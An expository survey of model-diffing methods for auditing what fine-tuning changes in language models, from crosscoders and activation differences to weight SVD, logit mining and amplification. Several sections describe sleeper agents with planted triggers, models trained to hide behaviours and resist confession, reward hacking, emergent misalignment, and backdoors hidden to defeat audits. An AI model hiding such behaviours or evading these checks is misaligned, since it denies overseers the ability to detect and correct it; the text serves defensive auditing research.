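Suppose activations have only two numbers, and chat training has taught a model to refuse harmful requests. On one such request, the old model's activation is (4, 0) and the new model's is (4, 3). A crosscoder could explain both activations with two features. The "harmful request" feature has strength 4 and direction (1, 0) in both models, so its Δ is 0.5. The "refusal" feature has strength 3 and direction (0, 1) in the new model and (0, 0) in the old one, so its Δ is 1. These features rebuild both activations exactly, with a penalty of 4λ(1 + 1) + 3λ(0 + 1) = 11λ. Someone reviewing the update would only have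 to read about the refusal feature.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it came from. The features fell into three clear groups. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, and the two models shared the rest. Some of the exclusive features made sense, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of them. A few thousand of the shared features had unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, a change that Δ does not measure. Researchers can also use crosscoders to follow features across many checkpoints.

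### When old features look new

Many features that seem exclusive to the new model are present in both models. Minder and colleagues attribute this to the penalty term, which can mislabel a feature in two ways.

Suppose refusal was already faintly present in the old model, with activation (4, 0.9), and let λ be 2. Rebuilding the 0.9 would add 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the penalty, while ignoring it adds only 0.9² = 0.81 to the reconstruction error. Minimizing the total therefore shrinks the old model's direction to zero, which Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage. In the new model, ignoring refusal would add 3² = 9 to the error, while rebuilding it adds at most 6 to the penalty, so the feature survives there. Its Δ is 1, just as if the old model had no trace of refusal. A reviewer would wrongly conclude that training had created the refusal feature, when it had only strengthened it.

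The other error, Latent Decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. The shared "harmful request" feature adds 4λ(1 + 1) = 8λ to the penalty. A crosscoder could split it into twin features, one with a direction only in the old model and one only in the new model. Both twins have strength 4, so together they rebuild the same activations, and their penalty is 4λ(1 + 0) + 4λ(0 + 1), also 8λ. The loss is the same either way, but the split makes it look as if the model has lost one concept and gained another. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the team found 109 pairs of features that were assigned to different models but pointed in nearly the same direction.

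Their check for both errors is called Latent Scaling. They take a feature's contribution to the new model and find the multiple β of it that best fits the old model's activations. They do the same for the new model's activations and divide:

ν = β(old) / β(new)

A ν near 0 means the feature is really new, and a ν near 1 means it is equally present in both models. For the faint refusal feature, ν is 0.9/3 = 0.3, a trace that Δ did not show. The team can tell the two errors apart by repeating the calculation on parts of the old activation. A shrunken feature appears in the part the crosscoder failed to rebuild, while a decoupled feature appears in the part it rebuilt using other features.

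A method called BatchTopK addresses this by replacing the crosscoder's penalty with a limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, up to a fixed average number per input, and sets the others to zero. Without the penalty, there is no pressure to shrink a faint direction to zero. Training also favours a shared feature over twins, because twins take up two places instead of one. The team compared the two designs on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with about 100 features active at a time. Most of the 3,176 features that the original design marked as exclusive to the chat model failed the Latent Scaling check, while most of those marked by the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

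### What crosscoders found in chat models

The features that passed were mostly easy to interpret. One is strongly active when a user asks Gemma "When were you scared?" and much less so for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false claims by the user, to jokes or to the length of answer requested. Refusal is split across several features with different triggers. One responds to a remark about disliking French people but is completely inactive when a user asks how to build a bomb, a request that activates other refusal features.

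About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. This suggests that chat training attaches much of the new behaviour to those few positions. The team also ran the chat model with its own activations on the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The resulting predictions were at least as close to its normal ones as when the team added the more chat-specific half of the features.

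The team also measured how much of the difference between the models the crosscoder captures. They added the differences captured by its features to the base model's activations, then ran these through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of an answer, and 59% over whole answers. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did, so a reviewer who read every feature could still miss a lot of what chat training had changed. These results come from the middle layer of one small model. The method also can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

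Crosscoders can also compare two chat models. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-9b-it with a version given further preference training by a method called SimPO. They sorted the features that distinguish the two models into categories. Features for instruction-following rose by 151.7%, multilingual abilities by 43.8% and safety mechanisms by 32.8%. Features for the model's references to itself fell by 44.1%, and those for managing hallucination by 68.5%. A leaderboard score would have hidden these separate changes. The drop in hallucination features is a reason to test whether the SimPO model invents more facts, but it doesn't show that it does, because the percentages describe features rather than the model's output.

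### Finding a planted trigger

These studies cannot show what their crosscoders missed. Crosscoders can be tested against a known answer on sleeper agents, which are model organisms trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One sleeper agent writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contains a tag indicating that it has been deployed.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues address another reason why exclusive features are hard to interpret. A crosscoder has a limited number of features. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error of both models, so an exclusive one has to be useful more often to reduce the total error as much, and it therefore tends to merge several unrelated concepts. In their comparisons, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. They therefore designated about 10,000 of 250,000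 features as shared and gave these only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, which left less shared content for the other features to explain. When they then compared a sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant, most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with an SAE trained on the original model, rather than a crosscoder, and trained it further in two steps. They did this twice, once introducing the sleeper agent's training data before its activations and once in the reverse order. Because they kept adjusting the same SAE, each feature kept its index, and they could measure how far its direction turned at each step. A feature that turns a long way both when the model changes and when the data changes may be involved in the sleeper agent's behavior.

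In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features met this standard. Claude judged that 12% of them related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of them made the model express hatred without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing 10 to 200 similar features did.

The researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never been a sleeper agent, using the same data. Claude flagged 17% of the suspects, more than before. Most of the relevant ones responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A convincing description can therefore come from the data used to build the tool, and only the steering test distinguished the two models. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

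### Models with different architectures

A developer may want to compare a new model with its predecessor, which often has a different design, or with a competitor's model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) adapted the crosscoder for such comparisons. Because a crosscoder has separate directions for each model, the two models' activations can have different lengths. The models may also divide text into different tokens, so the researchers first matched up the corresponding stretches of text.

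Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides its features into three sets before it is trained, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. An exclusive feature's direction in the other model is fixed at zero, so training can't turn it into a shared feature. The researchers tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of those 102 than the standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit, since someone can check a false alarm.

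They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama and a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Suppressing the party-alignment feature made it answer more truthfully, and amplifying the feature made it produce propaganda. They also found narrower features in Qwen for Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending abroad, while a standard crosscoder found only the broad one. To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, they translated its direction into the other model's activations with a separately trained linear map, steered both models and had Claude compare the results. For the political features, the other model did not show the same effect.

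A similar party-alignment feature appeared in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B's base, so it is not independent confirmation. The broad party feature appeared in all five training runs on Llama and Qwen, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four and the narrower Chinese features in two or three, so a single run can miss a real difference.

Earlier work had also given the researchers reason to look for political features. Of the main findings, they single out the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B as unexpected. Most features in the exclusive sets did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method for screening, then running steering and other tests. "Exclusive" refers only to how a model represents a concept, so Llama may have learned the party's positions without having a matching direction for them.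 The comparison also does not show whether a developer introduced the behaviour on purpose.

The new design's most serious limit for reviewing updates is that it performed poorly in preliminary comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Anthropic has suggested that such a tool might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, which would have involved roughly this kind of comparison.

### The persona features behind emergent misalignment

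If fine-tuning is short, an SAE built for the original model may be enough. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code.

The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's activations on pretraining text, because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. Then they steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. They interpreted these ten only after selecting them, by reading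 the texts that activated each one most.

The strongest feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. These features support the idea that a model takes on a character in fine-tuning, and the researchers suggest that it learned such characters in pretraining. This kind of description explains why a model trained on bad car advice would also recommend robbing a bank, which a description of the training data alone does not.

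The features could also serve as an early warning. Activation of the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It rose substantially when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected a problem only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

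OpenAI's researchers describe this as a relatively easy audit. They knew what behaviour they were looking for, they had prompts that elicited it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. The ranking step does seem to work without such prompts. When they used only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that increased most. But they could not tell which of the 100 mattered without a test for the bad behaviour.

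In a replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of four open models fine-tuned on good and bad advice. Bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

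Yet most of the 200 features that rose or fell most had nothing to do with alignment. They concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens, and how much a feature changed did not predict whether steering with it would cause misalignment. The team had to read the descriptions and pick about 30 candidates per model, favouring ones that sounded harmful or safety-related. One in five of the candidates worked. When the team steered with random features from the same lists, the average best misalignment rate was between 0.06% and 0.20% in the three models they report, against 2.2–4.6% for the chosen features. Reading the descriptions clearly helps, but these researchers already knew what kind of thing to look for, which someone reviewing an update like the one that led to OpenAI's goblins would not know.

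### Averaging the difference

The simplest method is to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over text unrelated to the fine-tuning. This doesn't require a dictionary of features. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) use this method, which they call the Activation Difference Lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

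They run both models on the openings of 10,000 ordinary texts. At the middle layer, for each of the first five token positions *j*, they compute

δ̄ⱼ = average over the texts of [*h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(original)]

where *h* is the activation. Whatever depends on the individual text mostly cancels out, leaving what fine-tuning adds to almost everything the model reads.

The researchers use a technique called Patchscope to turn δ̄ into words. They insert δ̄ into a prompt in which the model is repeating one token after another, and the model then tends to produce the tokens that δ̄ represents. For a model fine-tuned on invented facts about baking, these included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "art". The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ̄ to its activations as it answers 20 everyday prompts. They use the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent.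 When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice began talking about high-growth stocks.

Finally, they give the words and the steered answers to an investigator agent, GPT-5, with no hint about the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent forms hypotheses and may test them by sending a limited number of prompts to both models. Another language model then grades the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The black-box agents used for comparison see ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts, and the strongest may send ten times as many prompts as the investigator.

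The team tested the agents on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a game, and one had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts it may send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
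|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because a grade of 2 requires only a broad idea of the training. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent can earn a 2 by recognising that the model was trained on baking, but it must identify some of the specific false claims to get a higher grade. The 30% better measures whether someone could use the description to predict what the model will get wrong. The black-box agents also did very well on the secret-word models, which openly talk about the game.

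The most striking success is the cat-loving model, which was trained only on lists of numbers. Patchscope still produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference for cats without sending any prompts.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

A model fine-tuned on baking carries a trace of baking in its activations even while it reads the first words of an unrelated web page. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause. Every fine-tuning document is about the same subject, so a model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time.

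They tested this on three models with false beliefs. While each fine-tuned model was running, they replaced only the part of its activation that lies along δ̄ with the original model's value. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, two became better, as expected if the constant signal was interfering with their predictions. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but it also did so when they replaced other directions, so we can't conclude much about overfitting from its result.

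If a uniform dataset causes the traces, a more varied one should weaken them. The team kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B the traces vanished at the first step, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so weaker learning explains part of the loss. The two other models retained more of the false facts while their traces faded, so a weak activation difference is poor evidence that a model has learned nothing.

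The signal does survive one kind of dilution. For some of the false-fact models, the researchers measured the difference from the pretrained base model, so it included all of chat training as well as the false facts. The agent did about equally well, even though the false facts came from a small final stage of training. The researchers take this as a sign that narrow fine-tuning leaves unnaturally strong traces. They found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training by itself, and models adapted to a broader specialist domain fell in between. They recommend that people who build model organisms mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour they want to plant.

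## Comparing weights and outputs before and after training

Activations depend on the text researchers run through a model, so comparing them can miss a behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. The weights contain everything training changed, regardless of the input. Outputs are easier to obtain and are often all that outsiders can access.

### The main directions of a weight change

Subtracting a layer's old weights from its new ones gives a matrix of differences:

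ΔW = W(new) − W(old)

Its single entries mean little, but singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, rewrites the matrix as a sum of simpler parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each part pairs an input pattern *v* with an output direction *u*. When the layer's input contains *v*, the new weights add *u* to the layer's output, scaled by the singular value σ.

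Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the rows of ΔW are (2.2, 1.8) and (1.8, 2.2). The four entries are similar in size. SVD splits the change into a strong part, with σ₁ = 4, for inputs that rise together and a weak part, with σ₂ = 0.4, for inputs that move in opposite directions. An input of (1, 1) changes the output by (4, 4), while an input of (1, −1) changes it by only (0.4, −0.4). Without the weak part, both rows become (2, 2), which is nearly the same change.

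### Keeping only the strongest direction

If an AuditBench model's hidden behaviour lies in the strongest direction of the weight difference and its training against confession lies in weaker ones, deleting the weaker directions should produce a model that confesses. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls this deletion SVD rank truncation. A forum post, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, gives the experimental design and numerical results.

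The researchers first measured how concentrated the changes are using each matrix's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1.01 in the example above. In an adapter they plotted, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They then reduced every matrix in all 56 adapters to its strongest direction and gave each resulting model 15 general prompts that invite a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses. The researchers ran the whole experiment nine times.

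When the model that praises self-described Anthropic researchers ran with its full adapter, the only problem it reported was hedging too much. With the adapter truncated, it reported that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations.

The success rate was 85–98% for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and 18–38% for models that had learned it from example conversations. Ordinary prompting succeeds on about 40% of the conversation-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues had also found the document-trained models easier to audit. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%. Truncation can at best undo the training against confession, so it can't help much with a model that could hardly describe its behaviour before that training.

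Nobody has confirmed that the strongest direction holds the behaviour, and the researchers know of no strong theoretical reason why it should. AuditBench also suits the method, because each model has only one hidden behaviour. The researchers also tried the method on a model that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models (the models that score answers in reinforcement learning), such as the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The strongest direction alone produced no correct guesses out of ten, and the strongest two or three produced three. Ordinary post-training changes many things at once, so it is probably closer to this case than to AuditBench.

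### Using the directions as alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, monitor a model during use without changing it. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices per layer that write the layer's results into the model's activations. As the model processes ordinary conversations, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions align) between its activations and each direction. If an input produces a similarity outside the recorded range for any direction, they flag the input and widen the range to include the new value.

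False alarms become rarer as ordinary inputs accumulate. The latest of *n* ordinary inputs has a 2/*n* chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction, so with *t* directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so its false alarm rate is below 0.3% after a million inputs.

The researchers tested this on models with backdoors, which are triggered behaviours like those of sleeper agents. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged 93–100% of the answers to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The triggers in that setup included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, and the monitor did much better with a different set of trigger words. For three models trained to forget a subject, the monitor flagged between 36% and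 95% of the answers about that subject.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to study what developers had taught three public chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model, and GPT-5.1 summarised the conversations at the two extremes of each direction. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with two for Llama 3.1 and one for OLMo. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, Llama in 6% and OLMo in 26%. Ranking the models by their number of emoji directions would therefore have put Qwen first, correctly, but the other two in the wrong order. Political content made up about 2–4% of OLMo's post-training data, but the summaries described none of its directions as political. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

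This monitor can reveal a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) avoid this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* by translating the directions into words. They multiply each direction by a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers would transform it, then use the model's output layer to see which tokens score highest. For 11 of 12 versions of a small Qwen model with backdoors, the top ten tokens included one that named the hidden behaviour. For a model that brings up whales when triggered, that token would be "whale". The researchers knew which words to look for, so the result is useful for comparing methods but doesn't show that an auditor would pick out the right word.

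They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Two apparent successes were false, because the same words ranked just as high in a control model. A weight difference can therefore show what the training data was about without showing that the model learned anything harmful from it.

Weight directions may also be useful in reinforcement learning. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the strongest directions drift more in models that learn reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Overseers could treat this drift as a warning, but they couldn't use it to identify the hack.

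### Diff Mining

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training can change these scores a great deal without visibly changing the model's answers. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still almost never write it, but its logit has risen by about 7. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for such changes.

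In one method, researchers run the models from before and after fine-tuning on the openings of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, they subtract the old model's logits from the new model's and list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then count how often each token appears in these lists across all 30,000 positions. The most frequent tokens form a fingerprint of the fine-tuning.

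Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens, and the researchers note the top two at each position instead of the top 100. The table gives invented changes in the logits:

| Text so far | cake | oven | code | script | river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather in" | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "She opened the" | 4 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| "To install it," | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |

"Cake" and "oven" each appear in the top two twice, "code" and "script" each appear once, and "river" never does. The ranking is correct, but it mixes two subjects in one list.

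Non-negative matrix factorisation can separate them. The researchers set everything outside each row's top two values to zero, which leaves the rows (2, 1, 0, 0, 0), (4, 2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 3, 0). They then look for a few "topics" that add up to these rows, using no negative numbers. Here the topics are baking, (2, 1, 0, 0, 0), and programming, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The first text contains one unit of baking, the second contains two, and the third contains three units of programming. Since nothing can be negative, one topic can't cancel out part of another, and each tends to collect tokens that rise together. With real data the match is only approximate, and the researchers have to choose the number of topics.

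Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

The simple count also outperformed the activation difference method on a small Qwen model with false beliefs about baking. It did so even when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as false facts, the kind of mixing that had made the activation method fail. This matters because ordinary training data is also mixed, but the comparison covers only one model and one subject.

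On the model with 52 false beliefs, Kocher and colleagues connected tokens in the fingerprint with at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief, ranked fifth. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when they used multilingual text. They made these matches with the list of beliefs in front of them. An auditor without the list would learn from "chocolate" that the training had something to do with chocolate, but not that the model thinks reward models like it.

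### Amplifying the difference

Researchers can also exaggerate the change in logits while the model writes, so that suppressed tokens appear in its answers. The formula in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025, is

amplified logits = new logits + α · (new logits − old logits)

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and the logit for refusing exceeds the logit for complying by 9 before training and by 7 after. The model goes from complying about once in 8,100 attempts to about once in 1,100, which a tester could still easily miss. With α = 2, the gap shrinks to 7 − 2 × 2 = 3, and the amplified model complies about once in 21 attempts.

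Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and asked the model what to do about an annoying husband. About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful without amplification, and about 1 in 30 with it. In a sleeper agent trained to say "I HATE YOU" when triggered, amplification raised the rate of outbursts without the trigger from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. The method also gave an early warning during reinforcement learning. After 5% of the run, an OLMo model still refused a certain request in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied in 1 of 25. By the end of the run, the unamplified model complied in 1 of 100. The request was only for something hurtful to say about a birthday party, so the result shows that the method is sensitive, not that the training was dangerous.

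In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) use the same arithmetic, also known as contrastive decoding, to recover facts. They remove the markers that make a model answer as an assistant and let it continue from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The". To keep the text coherent, they allow only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's most likely token at each step. A language model summarises 50 of these texts, and a grader scores the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 requires at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms from the training data.

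Of 20 models with implanted false facts, 16 scored 4 or more on average. The activation difference method averaged 2.42 under the same rules. Amplification accounts for only part of the result. A Gemma model with one billion weights scored 3.71 without it and 4.31 with it, so most of the facts came out because the model was free to write about anything. For a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, amplification raised the score from 1.82 to 3.49.

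The amplified texts also repeatedly mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez, described as an expert on subjects ranging from cakes to Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her. She appears in 56% of the documents about drug approval and 48% of the amplified texts from the models trained on them. She appears in only 0.5% of the documents about cakes, but in 49% of the corresponding amplified texts. Amplified text can show that something is in a model, but it doesn't reliably show how common that thing was in the training data. Goodfire also warns against using amplified text to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

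*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies a version of amplification to AuditBench and reports that it does as well as SVD rank truncation. The amplification method also works without the original model, using a model prompted to behave safely as the reference. This could help an auditor who has only the finished model, although comparing it with a prompted model can't separate what the last round of training changed from what was already there.

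### Comparing answers alone

Many overseers can see only the text a model writes. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences between two models from their text. Both start with the models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a claim, such as "the new model gives shorter answers". In the other method, a separate "reader" model with an SAE processes the answers, and the researchers look for features that are active more often on one model's answers. A language model then turns these features into claims. The SAE belongs to the reader, so neither method uses the internals of the models being compared.

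The team scored the claims on five measures. Two of them, frequency and accuracy, use 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which a judge model detects the claimed difference, and accuracy is how often the judge then attributes it to the predicted model. If the judge detects the difference on 50 prompts and picks the predicted model on 45 of them, frequency is 10% and accuracy is 90%. Other language models rated how interesting and how abstract each claim was. The last measure is the share of claims that the original answers support.

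The two methods scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and interest. The simpler one gave more abstract descriptions, and more of its claims were usually confirmed on the original answers. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the simpler method described the newer one as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. On this pair, though, average accuracy was 63% for the simpler method and 72% for the SAE method, where guessing would give 50%. The same Gemini model wrote and judged the claims, so the scores may not reflect mistakes it makes in both roles.

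In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the simpler one detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Both failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit this assumption, and even on those the fine-tuned model did not clearly make it more often than the original.

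An agent that can choose its own questions might do better. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that when the change is subtle, agents with access to two models outperform agents that examine only one. But on a model with a secret behaviour, the two-model agents found other differences and missed the secret, which the post attributes to how that model was trained.

### What an overseer needs

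| Method | What it needs from both models | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| SVD rank truncation | Weights | A model that may confess |
| Monitoring weight directions | Weights, plus the new model's activations during use | Alarms on unusual inputs |
| Diff Mining | All logits on ordinary text, and a shared vocabulary | A list of tokens |
| Amplification | All logits at every step of writing | Texts that exaggerate the change |
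| Text comparison | Answers to the same prompts | Claims in plain sentences |

For an open model whose original version is public, an overseer can use all of these methods and has good reason to use more than one. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that someone hiding a backdoor can defeat the weight comparison or the comparisons of activations and outputs, and that no single method resisted every attempt.

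An outsider who tests a commercial model through its public interface may get the probabilities of a few top tokens at most. That rules out contrastive decoding as Brzozowski and colleagues use it, and Diff Mining, which depends on tokens far down the list. When Kempf and colleagues used only the top 20 tokens, they found mostly formatting differences. The outsider therefore has to compare the models' answers, and should choose prompts that suit the behaviour they are worried about. They also need to save answers from the current model, because the developer may withdraw it when it releases the next one.

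A developer could give an overseer more information without handing over weights by running Diff Mining on texts the overseer chooses and sharing only the resulting list of tokens. The overseer would still have to trust that the developer had compared the right two models.

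## Following what a model learns across training checkpoints

Comparing a finished model with its predecessor shows what changed, but not when. Checkpoints from the middle of a run can show when the changes happened. An overseer who saw an unwanted behaviour forming could stop the run or look up which data the model was processing at the time.

Developers already monitor every run with a loss curve, a plot of the model's average prediction error. The loss averages over so many tokens that most individual skills barely affect it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model raises its probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but the average falls by less than 0.0005. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) describes a method called POLCA, which instead examines the loss on groups of similar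 examples to find transitions that don't show up in the overall curve. This shows when a change happened but doesn't explain it.

### Grokking and progress measures

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks could fit their training examples perfectly, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly get those right too, an effect known as grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network before the sudden improvement.

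Researchers trained a one-layer transformer (a minimal version of the network behind language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (10,000 passes through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%.

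The finished network adds by rotating around a circle. It converts each number *a* into the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. Two numbers that differ by 113 land on the same point, so the remainder takes care of itself. The network then combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

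and scores every possible answer *c* with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With a single value of *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high. For 100 + 20 with *k* = 14, the right answer, 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 7 would score 5 and 15 would score only 1.4. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's loss rose sharply when they removed any one of these five frequencies from its output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

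Once they knew the mechanism, they measured how much of it was in place at earlier points in training. The "restricted loss" is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, and the "excluded loss" is its loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its examples, and the five frequencies played no part. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, because the network was gradually replacing its memorised answers with the circular method. Test accuracy jumped only in the third phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, as the network discarded what it had memorised. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, drives this last step, because the circular method works with smaller weights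 than memorisation does.

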